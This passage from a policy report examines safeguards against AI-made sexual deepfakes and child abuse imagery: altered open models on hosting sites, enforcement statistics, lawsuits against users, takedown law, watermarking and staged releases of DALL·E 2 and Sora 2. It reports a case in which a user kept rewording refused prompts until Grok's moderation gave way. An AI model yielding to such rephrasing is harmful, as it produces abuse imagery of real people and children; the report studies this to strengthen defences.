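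CSAM adds a legal difficulty because methods that make a model resist harmful training often require training on the harmful material, which developers generally cannot legally use. Kale and colleagues suggest preventing a model from learning about children and adult sexual content together, while still letting it learn about either one alone. They found almost no research on how to do this.

A developer can at least measure how quickly its safeguards fail under harmful further training. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and found that none described testing the model after such training. Black Forest Labs had its outside evaluator test FLUX.2 before, during and after the company's own fine-tuning. Those tests can show whether the fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, but not how long the safeguards would last against someone trying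 to remove them.

### Sites that host altered models

People who misuse an open model can download an alteration that someone else has made. This is usually a LoRA, a small add-on file that enables the model to depict one particular person, style or subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One of the people tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many makers said they had needed as few as 20 photographs.

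A closer look at 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger and more general site, found that 96% depicted women. These figures don't show how many models people used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", but makers had a reason to avoid these tags because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people. A single download can also result in anywhere from zero to thousands of harmful pictures.

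Civitai banned the pictures from its own pages but not the models that could make them elsewhere. Hugging Face's rule was stricter and forbade content published without the consent of the people it showed, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people on the site.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on the anonymous forum 4chan that July and August, perhaps because some sharing had moved there from Civitai. Still, the archive held only about a seventh as many models as Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made many models harder to find.

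*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the sexual models that 4chan users recommended for making fake nudes. Almost all the links led to one archive site, where 63% of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found a lower figure, with about 12% of the models they studied across eight hosting sites remaining accessible after the original site had banned them. The difference is unsurprising, because the 4chan sample consisted of models that people were actively sharing.

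Wang and colleagues identified 23,947 models advertised for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. The total includes models for lawful adult content and copied cartoon characters, and counts each version and copy separately, so it is not a count of tools for abuse. Of these, 935 were for depicting real people and another 1,105 fell into the category of minors in sexual contexts. The 935 doesn't show a fall from the 34,439 found by Hawkins and colleagues, who counted by tag, because Wang and colleagues searched for words associated with harmful uses.

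Kamachee and colleagues argue that removal is worthwhile even when copies survive, because many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare it with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no lawful substitute. But extra effort should discourage some people in both cases.

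### The case for open release

Most altered models are not meant to depict real people. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, 7% of Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of FLUX versions were meant to depict a real person. Artists and small companies use the others for particular styles and products. They run them on their own computers, so they don't depend on a developer's prices or rules.

Open models also make independent research possible. Creţu and colleagues could retrain Stable Diffusion on filtered data, and Yousaf and colleagues could measure how safety training had changed its text encoder. Nobody outside OpenAI can do either with ChatGPT's image model. Kamachee and colleagues blame a small number of open models for much of the NCII problem, but they still value open release because it allows this research and keeps control of AI from being concentrated in a few companies.

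Refusing to release a new model wouldn't withdraw the old ones either, but new releases can add to the harm. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX, which was better than earlier open models and easier to adapt.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers could greatly reduce the harm without giving up open release, mainly by filtering sexual images out of the training data. Their best evidence is Stable Diffusion 2.x, a filtered model whose users could go back to an unfiltered one. Filtering would therefore probably achieve more if several developers did it at once. It would preserve most of the benefits of openness, because researchers can examine a filtered model just as freely. It would mainly disadvantage people who make lawful adult art and anyone whose ordinary pictures the filter removes by mistake.

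## What do usage policies, account enforcement and image marking add?

A usage policy changes neither the model nor its filters. It reduces harm by affecting what people choose to do, which depends partly on the penalty they can expect for breaking the rules:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a penalty once detected × severity of the penalty

If a developer notices half of all breaches and punishes one in ten of those, it punishes only one breach in twenty. Deterrence also depends on how likely users think punishment is. Someone who has never heard of anybody losing an account may think the chance is close to zero.

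The wording of the rules is seldom the weak point in safeguards against the worst harms. Google's policy forbids both child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). OpenAI's rules on minors cover fiction as well as pictures. It bans users who try to get its models to write stories that put minors in sexual situations, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. Rules on public figures are looser, as OpenAI's opt-out system showed.

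In its European report for 2024, OpenAI listed penalties ranging from disabling a shared conversation's link to closing the user's account, which it reserved for egregious cases such as uploading CSAM.

### Noticing a breach

Crude requests are easy to find. For *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected 1,625 requests for abusive images that X users had sent to Grok during one hour on January 7, 2026. More than half contained similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample probably exaggerates how repetitive the requests were, but X could have found them the same way.

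CIR also found that prolific accounts were responsible for "substantive proportions" of the abuse. It doesn't give their share, which a developer would need to estimate how much closing those accounts would help. Closing 20 accounts could quickly remove much of the abuse if they made half the requests, but would have little effect if they made 5%. An hour of data is also too little to distinguish habitual abusers from people who happened to be very active that morning.

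Only six of the 20 most prolific accounts had joined in 2025, so most were not newly opened throwaway accounts. CIR found at least a partial location for 16 of the 20, in ten or more countries. X could have suspended all 20 under a single policy, whereas prosecuting their users would have involved many police forces and different laws.

Requests in a private chat are harder for outsiders to see, so detection depends on the developer's monitoring and on user reports. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form with an account registered to a 13-year-old. It received one reply in two weeks, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports it submitted concerned harmful text, not images. OpenAI may have acted on some of them without replying, but users who get no answer have little reason to report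 anything again.

### What the published counts measure

Developers publish more about reports to the authorities than about penalties. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of reports the company sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. xAI's figures come from a letter its head of government affairs for the Americas sent to the U.S. Senate (Fernández, 2026) and from a court complaint quoted by the television station KEYT (2026). Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, also publishes figures on bans and appeals, but these cover breaches of any of its rules, including use from an unsupported country.

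| Company and period | Reports to NCMEC | Account penalties | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Published separately for the EU | Published separately for the EU |
| xAI, 2025 | Over 135,000 | Not in the letter | Not in the letter |
| xAI, 2026 up to April 22 | Over 127,000 | Not in the letter | Not in the letter |
| xAI, 2026, as stated in July | 73,604 | 52,222 suspensions | Not in the quoted figures |
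| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | 11.4 million bans | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded |

xAI's two totals for 2026 can't be counting the same thing, since a running total doesn't fall between April and July. One possible explanation is that the April figure included old reports that xAI had sent again with more detail. By January 10 it had done this for 28,255 users.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. OpenAI notes that it may send several reports about the same user or picture, and that its totals include follow-up reports. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions in its European figures, so a large number of "suspensions" could consist mostly of warnings. It also counts each action separately when it takes more than one over a single piece of content.

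Most totals also don't separate people making new abuse images from people uploading old ones. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known images. NCMEC's 2025 figures, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), include over 145,000 reports of people using generative AI to engage with or alter an abuse file without a text prompt. That is nearly five times the number of reports about people who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to make new material. The "Generative AI" label itself is unreliable because, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies tick that box on NCMEC's form for different reasons.

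Appeals offer some evidence about wrongful penalties. About 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned appealed, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded. If every other ban was correct, about 0.4% of bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, about 11% were wrong, or about 1.2 million people. The true figure is probably between the two, because innocent users have more reason to appeal but many won't bother. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Image developers should publish the same figures for their image rules, because when real breaches are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be wrong.

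### From a report to a penalty

Detecting an offender achieves little if the report doesn't help police find them. NCMEC originally judged more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports (over 120,000) unusable because they contained too little information about the user. None of the 2,838 reports from Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, contained usable location information.

xAI has since improved its reports and sent the earlier ones again. They now include details such as the user's name, email address and internet address, and the prompt where there was one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). A reader who looked only at the 2025 total would have seen a company reporting abuse on a large scale, when police could act on few of the reports.

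In its July complaint, xAI said that its 2026 reports had led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. An offender's risk of arrest may be higher, because one person can be the subject of many reports and investigations take months. But most people xAI reports probably won't be arrested soon, and for them the most immediate penalty is losing an account.

An account ban is a weak penalty if the user can open another account. CIR argues that requiring a paid subscription helps, because billing details make users easier to trace and help services avoid readmitting banned users by mistake, although some services accept cryptocurrency. Charging for access also means that the service earns money from any abuse it fails to stop.

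### Suing users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters called it one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over explicit images (Quartz, 2026). xAI alleged that he had opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. It asked for damages and a permanent ban.

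According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI also says in its complaint that Grok refused the man's prompts and that he kept altering them to get around its moderation. xAI presents this as evidence of his guilt, but it is equally evidence that Grok's safeguards could fail against a persistent user with no special skill.

xAI brought a second suit in August, against an Arkansas photographer. Police had arrested him in June, and he faces over 200 charges, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). The allegation is that he used Grok to make sexually explicit images from photographs of his clients' children. xAI argues that he, and not the company, is responsible for the images, as Schonauer (2026), in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*,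 reports.

These suits probably add little deterrence. Police had already arrested both men, and someone who isn't deterred by prison is unlikely to worry much about breach of contract. The suits may do more for xAI's legal position. When xAI filed the first one, it was defending itself in London and Baltimore against claims that it is responsible for what Grok makes. A court could find both the user and the company responsible, so winning against a user wouldn't show that the safeguards were adequate.

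### Getting pictures taken down

Once someone has posted a picture, the platform's policy is the one that matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X enforced its policy. They generated nude pictures of five invented women and used face recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted each picture from ten new accounts, making 50 posts, and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

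X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, with the fastest removal taking about 13 hours. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. X's policy called for immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but X did not penalize or message the five accounts in the other group. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group.

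The 50 results are not independent, because X handled the copyright reports in batches, one woman at a time. The posts also averaged only about eight views, and moderators might act faster on a picture that is spreading. The two kinds of report differed in wording too, since a copyright notice must include a legal statement. None of this seems enough to explain a split of 25 to none. Li and colleagues attribute it to the law, which required X to act on copyright notices but not on reports of sexual abuse.

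Copyright is a poor substitute for an effective rule. The person in a photograph often doesn't own the copyright, because someone else took the picture. A copyright notice also requires the sender's name and street address, which X passes on to the user who posted the picture. That could be dangerous for a victim of a stalker or a former partner. In the researchers' trial runs, removing one copy left identical copies online.

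The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and its first steps included warning those 12 websites. NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026).

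By the deadline, 15 of 16 large apps and platforms had some way to report a sexual deepfake, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Some of the reporting forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. Indicator checked only whether the forms existed. Repeating the 2024 test on X would be a good way to find out whether platforms remove reported deepfakes.

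Faster removal risks more wrongful removals. Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the short deadline, the threat of large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to remove images without investigating. She worries about false reports against trans people and against sex workers who consented to their own pictures. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Act gives the person who posted an image no right of appeal and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. It urges platforms to publish how many requests they receive and what they do with them.

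### Did the new law deter anyone?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether two events, treated as a single shock, had a deterrent effect on three forums where people share or request sexual fakes. One forum was 4chan, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid advertising them. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual fakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

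To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of each forum into a weighted mix that had closely followed the fakes section before the shock. This is called a synthetic control. The gap between the fakes section and the mix afterwards is the estimated effect. They followed the forums from November 2024 to September 2025:

| Forum section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the shock | p-value |
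|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis on each comparison section as if the shock had affected it, then checking how the section it actually affected ranked. The 4chan ranking had only ten sections, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10.

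Five of the seven measures rose and none clearly fell, which is good evidence against a large, immediate deterrent effect on these forums. The evidence is much weaker for the claim, which the paper makes in places, that the shock caused the rises. AI image tools were improving during the same months, which would have increased the number of fakes without affecting most other pornography. Website A's rise began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, so its figures around the vote are hard to interpret.

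Some of the growth on Website A could also have come from users moving there from MrDeepfakes, so the total number of fakes might not have risen. But MrDeepfakes had only 48,734 posts by an earlier count, an average of about 130 a week over its seven years. Unless it had become much busier by the end, its former users can't account for the whole increase.

The study mostly tested the threat of penalties rather than their use. The duty to remove images had not begun, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three forums, so users who expected no consequences would have been right. The results therefore don't show that firm enforcement would fail.

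The Act also doesn't cover many of the people involved. Of 1,000 opening posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled from the 4chan section, 86% were requests for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. According to *It Takes a Forum*, users on such forums know that the law penalises platforms and people who share images, but not those who request them, teach others or promote the tools. A developer's usage policy can forbid the request itself. It may deter a teenager with a ChatGPT account more easily than committed members of these forums, though no study here has tested this.

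### Conditions in open-weight licences

Some licences for open-weight models contain behavioural clauses, which forbid using the model for certain purposes. Someone who breaks such a clause loses permission to use the model, and the developer could in principle sue. But the developer would seldom have the kind of evidence that xAI had about its user's accounts and prompts.

Altered models on public hosting sites are easier to find, so a host can enforce its terms even when the original developer can't enforce a licence. But Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the hosts' terms had loopholes and enforcement was lacking. Pressure from suppliers appears to have achieved more, since it contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people and to the closure of MrDeepfakes.

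### What marking an image can do

OpenAI's two kinds of mark, C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark, fail under different conditions. The developer signs the metadata with a secret digital key, so anyone with the matching public key can tell whether the metadata has been altered. But the signature can't stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot doesn't include the metadata, and apps and websites can drop it when they save a new copy of the picture.

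The watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. It is designed to survive ordinary cropping and compression, though heavy editing may destroy it. Finding it requires a detector built for that watermark. Using both metadata and a watermark makes sense, because the metadata carries more information and the watermark is harder to lose by accident.

A missing mark tells us very little about whether a picture is real or fake, because ordinary photographs usually have none and users of open-weight models can leave it out. Marks are therefore better for showing that a picture is fake than that it is real.

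Marking works best against deception, where the harm depends on people believing the picture. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe loses most of its power to mislead if it carries a clear label. But the mark has to survive reposting, the platform has to check for it and display a label, and the viewer has to notice the label. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, only about 41% of viewers would be warned.

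For NCII, a label does little even when every step works, because the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Website A's section for sexual fakes has "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" in its title, so visitors know the pictures are not real and go there for that reason. The sexual images that Fontana and colleagues found on X came from Grok's own account, where anyone could see that an AI had made them. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

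CIR lists image marking among the basic safeguards that might explain why abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been less visible than abuse of Grok. Both products also filter or prohibit sexual requests, and ChatGPT's images appear in a private chat unless someone shares them, so the comparison can't show that marking helped.

A mark can still help a victim afterwards by supporting their word when an employer or school asks whether a picture is real, and by identifying the company whose tool made the picture. That company can then look for the account responsible, if it has kept records and has a way for victims to ask.

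## Does staged access reduce harm?

A developer often learns what is wrong with its filters and rules only when people misuse the system after release. Staged access keeps the number of users small while the developer finds and repairs these faults. Whether this reduces harm depends on what the developer can learn from a small group and what it does with that knowledge.

### The gradient of release

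Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a system on a scale with six levels, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

| Level | What people outside the company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only look at samples the developer has picked | Google's image generator Imagen, as first announced |
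| Gradual or staged | More at each stage | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the system through the developer's own website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, but not see every component, such as the training data | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
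| Fully open | Run, alter and inspect everything | The language model BLOOM |

More open release makes outside research easier but control harder. Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale, because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels each describe a fixed degree of access. At several levels, the developer also chooses whether to admit only selected users or the whole public, so a hosted system can have 400 users or 400 million.

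Staging could reduce harm in three ways. It limits how many people can misuse the tool while its safeguards are unproven. It can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them. And it gives others, such as social media platforms and makers of detection tools, time to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases.

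Staged access requires the developer to keep control of the model. Stability AI began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days, and the company could not take them back.

### DALL·E 2, April to November 2022

DALL·E 2 is the best-documented staged release of an image generator. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it, and one of their main suggestions was to release the first version only to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI took the advice and at first gave access to about 400 people, including employees, board members and hand-picked academics and creatives, for non-commercial use only. OpenAI's later *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives a count of 200 "artists, researchers,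 and trusted users", which may leave out its own staff.

| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | A few hundred trusted users | |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people each week | 3 million images so far |
| July 20 | A million people from the waitlist, invited over several weeks | |
| September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
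| November 3 | Also software developers, through the API | Over 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, says the company "slowly added more users". That is true up to July. At 1,000 a week, OpenAI would have added about 9,000 people in the nine weeks after May 18. It then began inviting a million, roughly a hundred times as many. By November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), users were making more images in a day than the early users had made in total by mid-May.

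OpenAI changed the system before the million users arrived. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) credits the preview with several improvements, including more accurate filters and blocks on the likenesses of public figures. The system had also begun rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces. That rule probably mattered most for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Early users also flagged biased images, which helped OpenAI develop and evaluate its fix for prompts such as "firefighter", according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. But OpenAI already knew about the bias and had included examples in the risk document it published with the preview. The preview may have improved the fix without being how OpenAI found the problem. OpenAI published no misuse rates from before and after it changed the filters, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the changes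 prevented.

OpenAI relied on early users' cooperation for one safeguard, asking them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company believed this request had reduced potential harm, but gave no figures. Such a request may well work with a few hundred people who value their access, but it would be a weak safeguard with a million strangers. By July, OpenAI was using technical methods to stop the system from making photorealistic faces of real individuals.

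### What the preview's figures leave out

Jang reported that less than 0.05% of the images users had downloaded or publicly shared were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, so at most 0.015% of the images, or about one in 6,700, were confirmed violations. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been up to 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. The real numbers must be lower, but OpenAI didn't publish how many images users had downloaded or shared.

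The 30% is the share of flags that were correct, so it doesn't account for violations that were never flagged. If the monitoring flagged only one violation in ten, the true rate could have been as high as one in 670.

The figures also exclude images that users neither downloaded nor shared, though a user can keep such an image by taking a screenshot. OpenAI had asked people not to share realistic faces, so the images most relevant to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) were probably underrepresented in the count.

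The largest problem with this evidence is that OpenAI had picked the users, who knew it was watching, and many of them had reputations to protect. There were also very few of them. With 400 users, 3 million images would average 7,500 each, which is a lot of evidence about the model but very little about how people OpenAI hadn't picked would behave.

Suppose one member of the public in 1,000 would try to make a sexual fake of someone they know. A random group of 400 people would have about a two-in-three chance of including no such person. A random group of 9,400, roughly the number who could have had access by July 20, would include about nine. OpenAI could therefore have learned much more about misuse from the May expansion than from the April preview, provided that people on the waitlist resembled the later public. The July beta announcement includes no new rate of violations.

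### How rare a harm can a small stage detect?

OpenAI didn't say what kinds of violation it had confirmed. Suppose that none of them was a sexual image of a real person. The 3/n rule for filter tests with no failures also applies here, except that monitoring may miss some cases. If it detects a share q of them, the highest true rate p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record over n images is:

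p ≈ 3 / (n × q)

For 3 million images, it gives these limits:

| Share of cases the monitoring detects | Highest compatible rate | Cases in a billion images at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Half | 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

A product with no failures in 3 million images could therefore still have thousands of victims once it is popular. The limits are also too optimistic, because the formula requires images that are independent and typical of later use, and images from a few hundred selected people are neither.

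DALL·E 2's users would have needed about 500 days to make a billion images at their September 2022 rate. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that people were making 4 billion a week, or a billion in less than two days. A developer that releases to everyone at once now has far less time to notice a rare harm before it happens a thousand times.

A small stage is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. A fault that affects one image in 1,000 would appear about 3,000 times in 3 million images. Well-meaning users would run into faults of this kind, such as bias and accidental sexualisation. NCII mostly depends on someone wanting to make it, so a developer has to test deliberately for whether the model can produce it, using the kind of tests described earlier, before and during the first stage.

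### Sora 2's invitations

OpenAI used invitations again for Sora 2, the video generator and social app it launched on September 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) presents the limited invitations as part of its safety approach, along with a ban on uploading videos and stricter moderation of content involving minors. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), instead says the invitations were meant to make sure people came in with their friends, and adds that use was subject to limits on computing power. All of these reasons may be genuine, but they call for different decisions. A company short of computing power can widen access as soon as it has more, whatever its monitoring has found.

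The invitations restricted numbers only loosely. Each one covered the user plus four others, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches Sora app for AI video creation with TikTok-style features*. If every newcomer brought in four more, 1,000 initial users would lead to about a million newcomers in the fifth round. People downloaded the app a million times in under five days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*, although some of them must have been waiting for an invitation. People could also avoid the queue by using another service, Invideo, which was offering Sora 2 to everyone in any country, with no waitlist, according to BetaNews' *Text-to-video app Sora surges past 1 million downloads*.

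OpenAI's Sora app limited who could make videos, but anyone could watch them. While the app was still invitation-only, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police spread across social media, according to Michigan Public (2025). TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that OpenAI blocked depictions of King in mid-October, only after his estate asked it to.

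Staging partly succeeded here, since OpenAI discovered a serious problem and changed the system before opening it to everyone. But the videos had already harmed King's family, and the warning came from people outside the trial. More filter testing might not have helped. According to the system card, the safeguards in tests stopped 98.4% of sexual videos using a person's likeness, but the King videos exposed a gap in the rules. OpenAI had deliberately allowed depictions of historical figures because it saw "strong free speech interests" in them.

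### Image releases in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 image releases had no invitation stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that Images 2.0 was open to all ChatGPT users, including free users, on its first day. Only paying subscribers got thinking mode, but a paywall, like the one xAI put on Grok's image tool, selects users by willingness to pay rather than trustworthiness. OpenAI began rolling out Images 2.5 to every tier on the day of its announcement, and in November it introduced Images 2.6 in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API at the same time.

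The closest thing to a preview seems to have been a test of picture quality. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026) reports that three early variants of an unreleased model appeared briefly in OpenAI's API that October, then in comparisons where people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made them. OpenAI can use these votes to learn which model makes better pictures, but not whether the model would make a fake nude of a classmate.

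Releasing the 2026 models without an invitation-only stage is defensible. Each replaced an earlier model in a product that already had filters, monitoring and millions of users, whereas DALL·E 2 was new to almost everyone. But the new models are better at editing photographs, and OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 did not confirm that the model's safeguards had improved as much.

A company with a large product can also run a much better trial than OpenAI could in 2022. If OpenAI gave a new model to a random group of users who make 0.1% of its images, that group would produce about 4 million images in a week, more than the DALL·E 2 preview had produced by mid-May. These would be ordinary users, and everyone still on the old model would be a comparison group. A jump in blocked requests or complaints in the trial group would be a useful warning. OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.5 mentions no such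 trial.

### What a stage needs in order to work

Staging access only delays release unless the developer decides in advance what criteria must be met before widening it. Jang wrote in May 2022 that OpenAI hoped to bring people in faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. In July the company said its improvements had helped it gain that confidence, but it didn't publish what results would have made it wait. In Sora 2's system card, OpenAI likewise promises to learn from use and refine the system, but doesn't say what would justify admitting the next group of users. Without a threshold, almost any result can seem good enough, especially when a million people are on the waitlist.

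The formula for p can be used to limit how far a developer expands access at each stage. After n images with no detected case, the next m images could contain up to about 3m / (n × q) cases. Suppose a developer has a clean record over 3 million images, detects half of all cases and will risk no more than ten in the next stage. It can then allow about 5 million more images before reviewing the record again. A hundredfold expansion, to 300 million images, would risk up to about 600 cases. The limit of ten is arbitrary, and for child sexual abuse material a developer might reasonably refuse to accept any number. But to set even a debatable limit, the developer has to state how much harm it is prepared to risk.

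The second requirement is monitoring that can detect the harm. The developer needs to estimate q, and can do so by having testers send forbidden requests, using photographs of consenting adults, without warning the monitoring team. If the team notices 30 of 100, q is about 0.3 for requests of that kind. Monitoring users isn't enough, because the people in the pictures often aren't users. King's estate could get OpenAI's attention, but a teenager whose invited classmate makes pictures of them needs a complaint form that works without an account, and someone to answer it.

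The developer must also be willing to stop a release, which is technically easy when the system is hosted. Solaiman recounts that Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Commercial pressure makes stopping harder. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up. OpenAI also started selling image credits on the day it began inviting a million people, so pausing after that would have meant losing money.

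OpenAI eventually closed Sora, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to narrow the company's focus. A critic quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* argued that the app had already made people used to doubting what they see, and that the consequences would outlast the app.

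### Objections to staging

Competitors can make a careful release look pointless by opening their own models sooner. Midjourney opened to the public in July 2022 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights in August, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API*, so people still on the waitlist for DALL·E 2 could use those instead. OpenAI removed the waitlist in September. It said that safety improvements had made this possible, though it probably also felt pressure from rivals.

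This objection assumes that everyone on the waitlist would have switched to another tool, which is as doubtful as assuming the same of users blocked by a filter. Staging was also more useful in April than in September, because the public had few tools as good as DALL·E 2 for the first few months. A developer therefore gains little from a slow release when it is catching up. It gains most when its system can do something others can't, so it has less excuse to hurry then.

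A preview may itself speed up competitors' work. In its risk document for DALL·E 2, quoted by Vox, OpenAI conceded that showing what the technology could do might "motivate various actors to increase their investment" in it. Stable Diffusion's release four months after the preview began is weak evidence of imitation, because its developers may have been going to release it then anyway.

The objection that a preview advertises the technology applies to any announcement of the system, since a full release would have advertised it at least as well. The alternative would be to keep the system secret while research on its risks caught up. Brundage defended the limited preview by saying that "there's a lot you can't predict". Vox answered that many of the problems were already known. Both points seem right, which suggests fixing the known problems first and using the preview to look for others.

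The months between stages are useful to both rivals and defenders. To help defenders more than rivals, a developer has to do something specifically for them, such as giving sample images to people who build detectors, or telling platforms and victims' helplines what the new system can do. Solaiman writes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. DALL·E 2 went from its preview to open sign-up in less than six months, and OpenAI's announcements describe what the company did during that time but not what anyone else did.

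The last objection concerns who gets early access. DALL·E 2's first users were OpenAI employees and people the company had chosen. Solaiman warns that limiting access leaves critical decisions with the company, while the people most affected by AI systems are rarely inside large technology firms. Early access can also be worth money. The preview was non-commercial, but in July OpenAI gave users the right to sell images they had made during it.

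OpenAI was wrong to favour insiders when choosing its users, but a developer can stage a release without doing so. After a short first trial with trusted people, it could draw most users at random from the waitlist and reserve places for victims' helplines and for independent researchers who are free to publish what they find. Random selection would be fairer to everyone waiting and would make the early results a better guide to how the public will behave.

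## What did the restrictions on Grok's image tool achieve?

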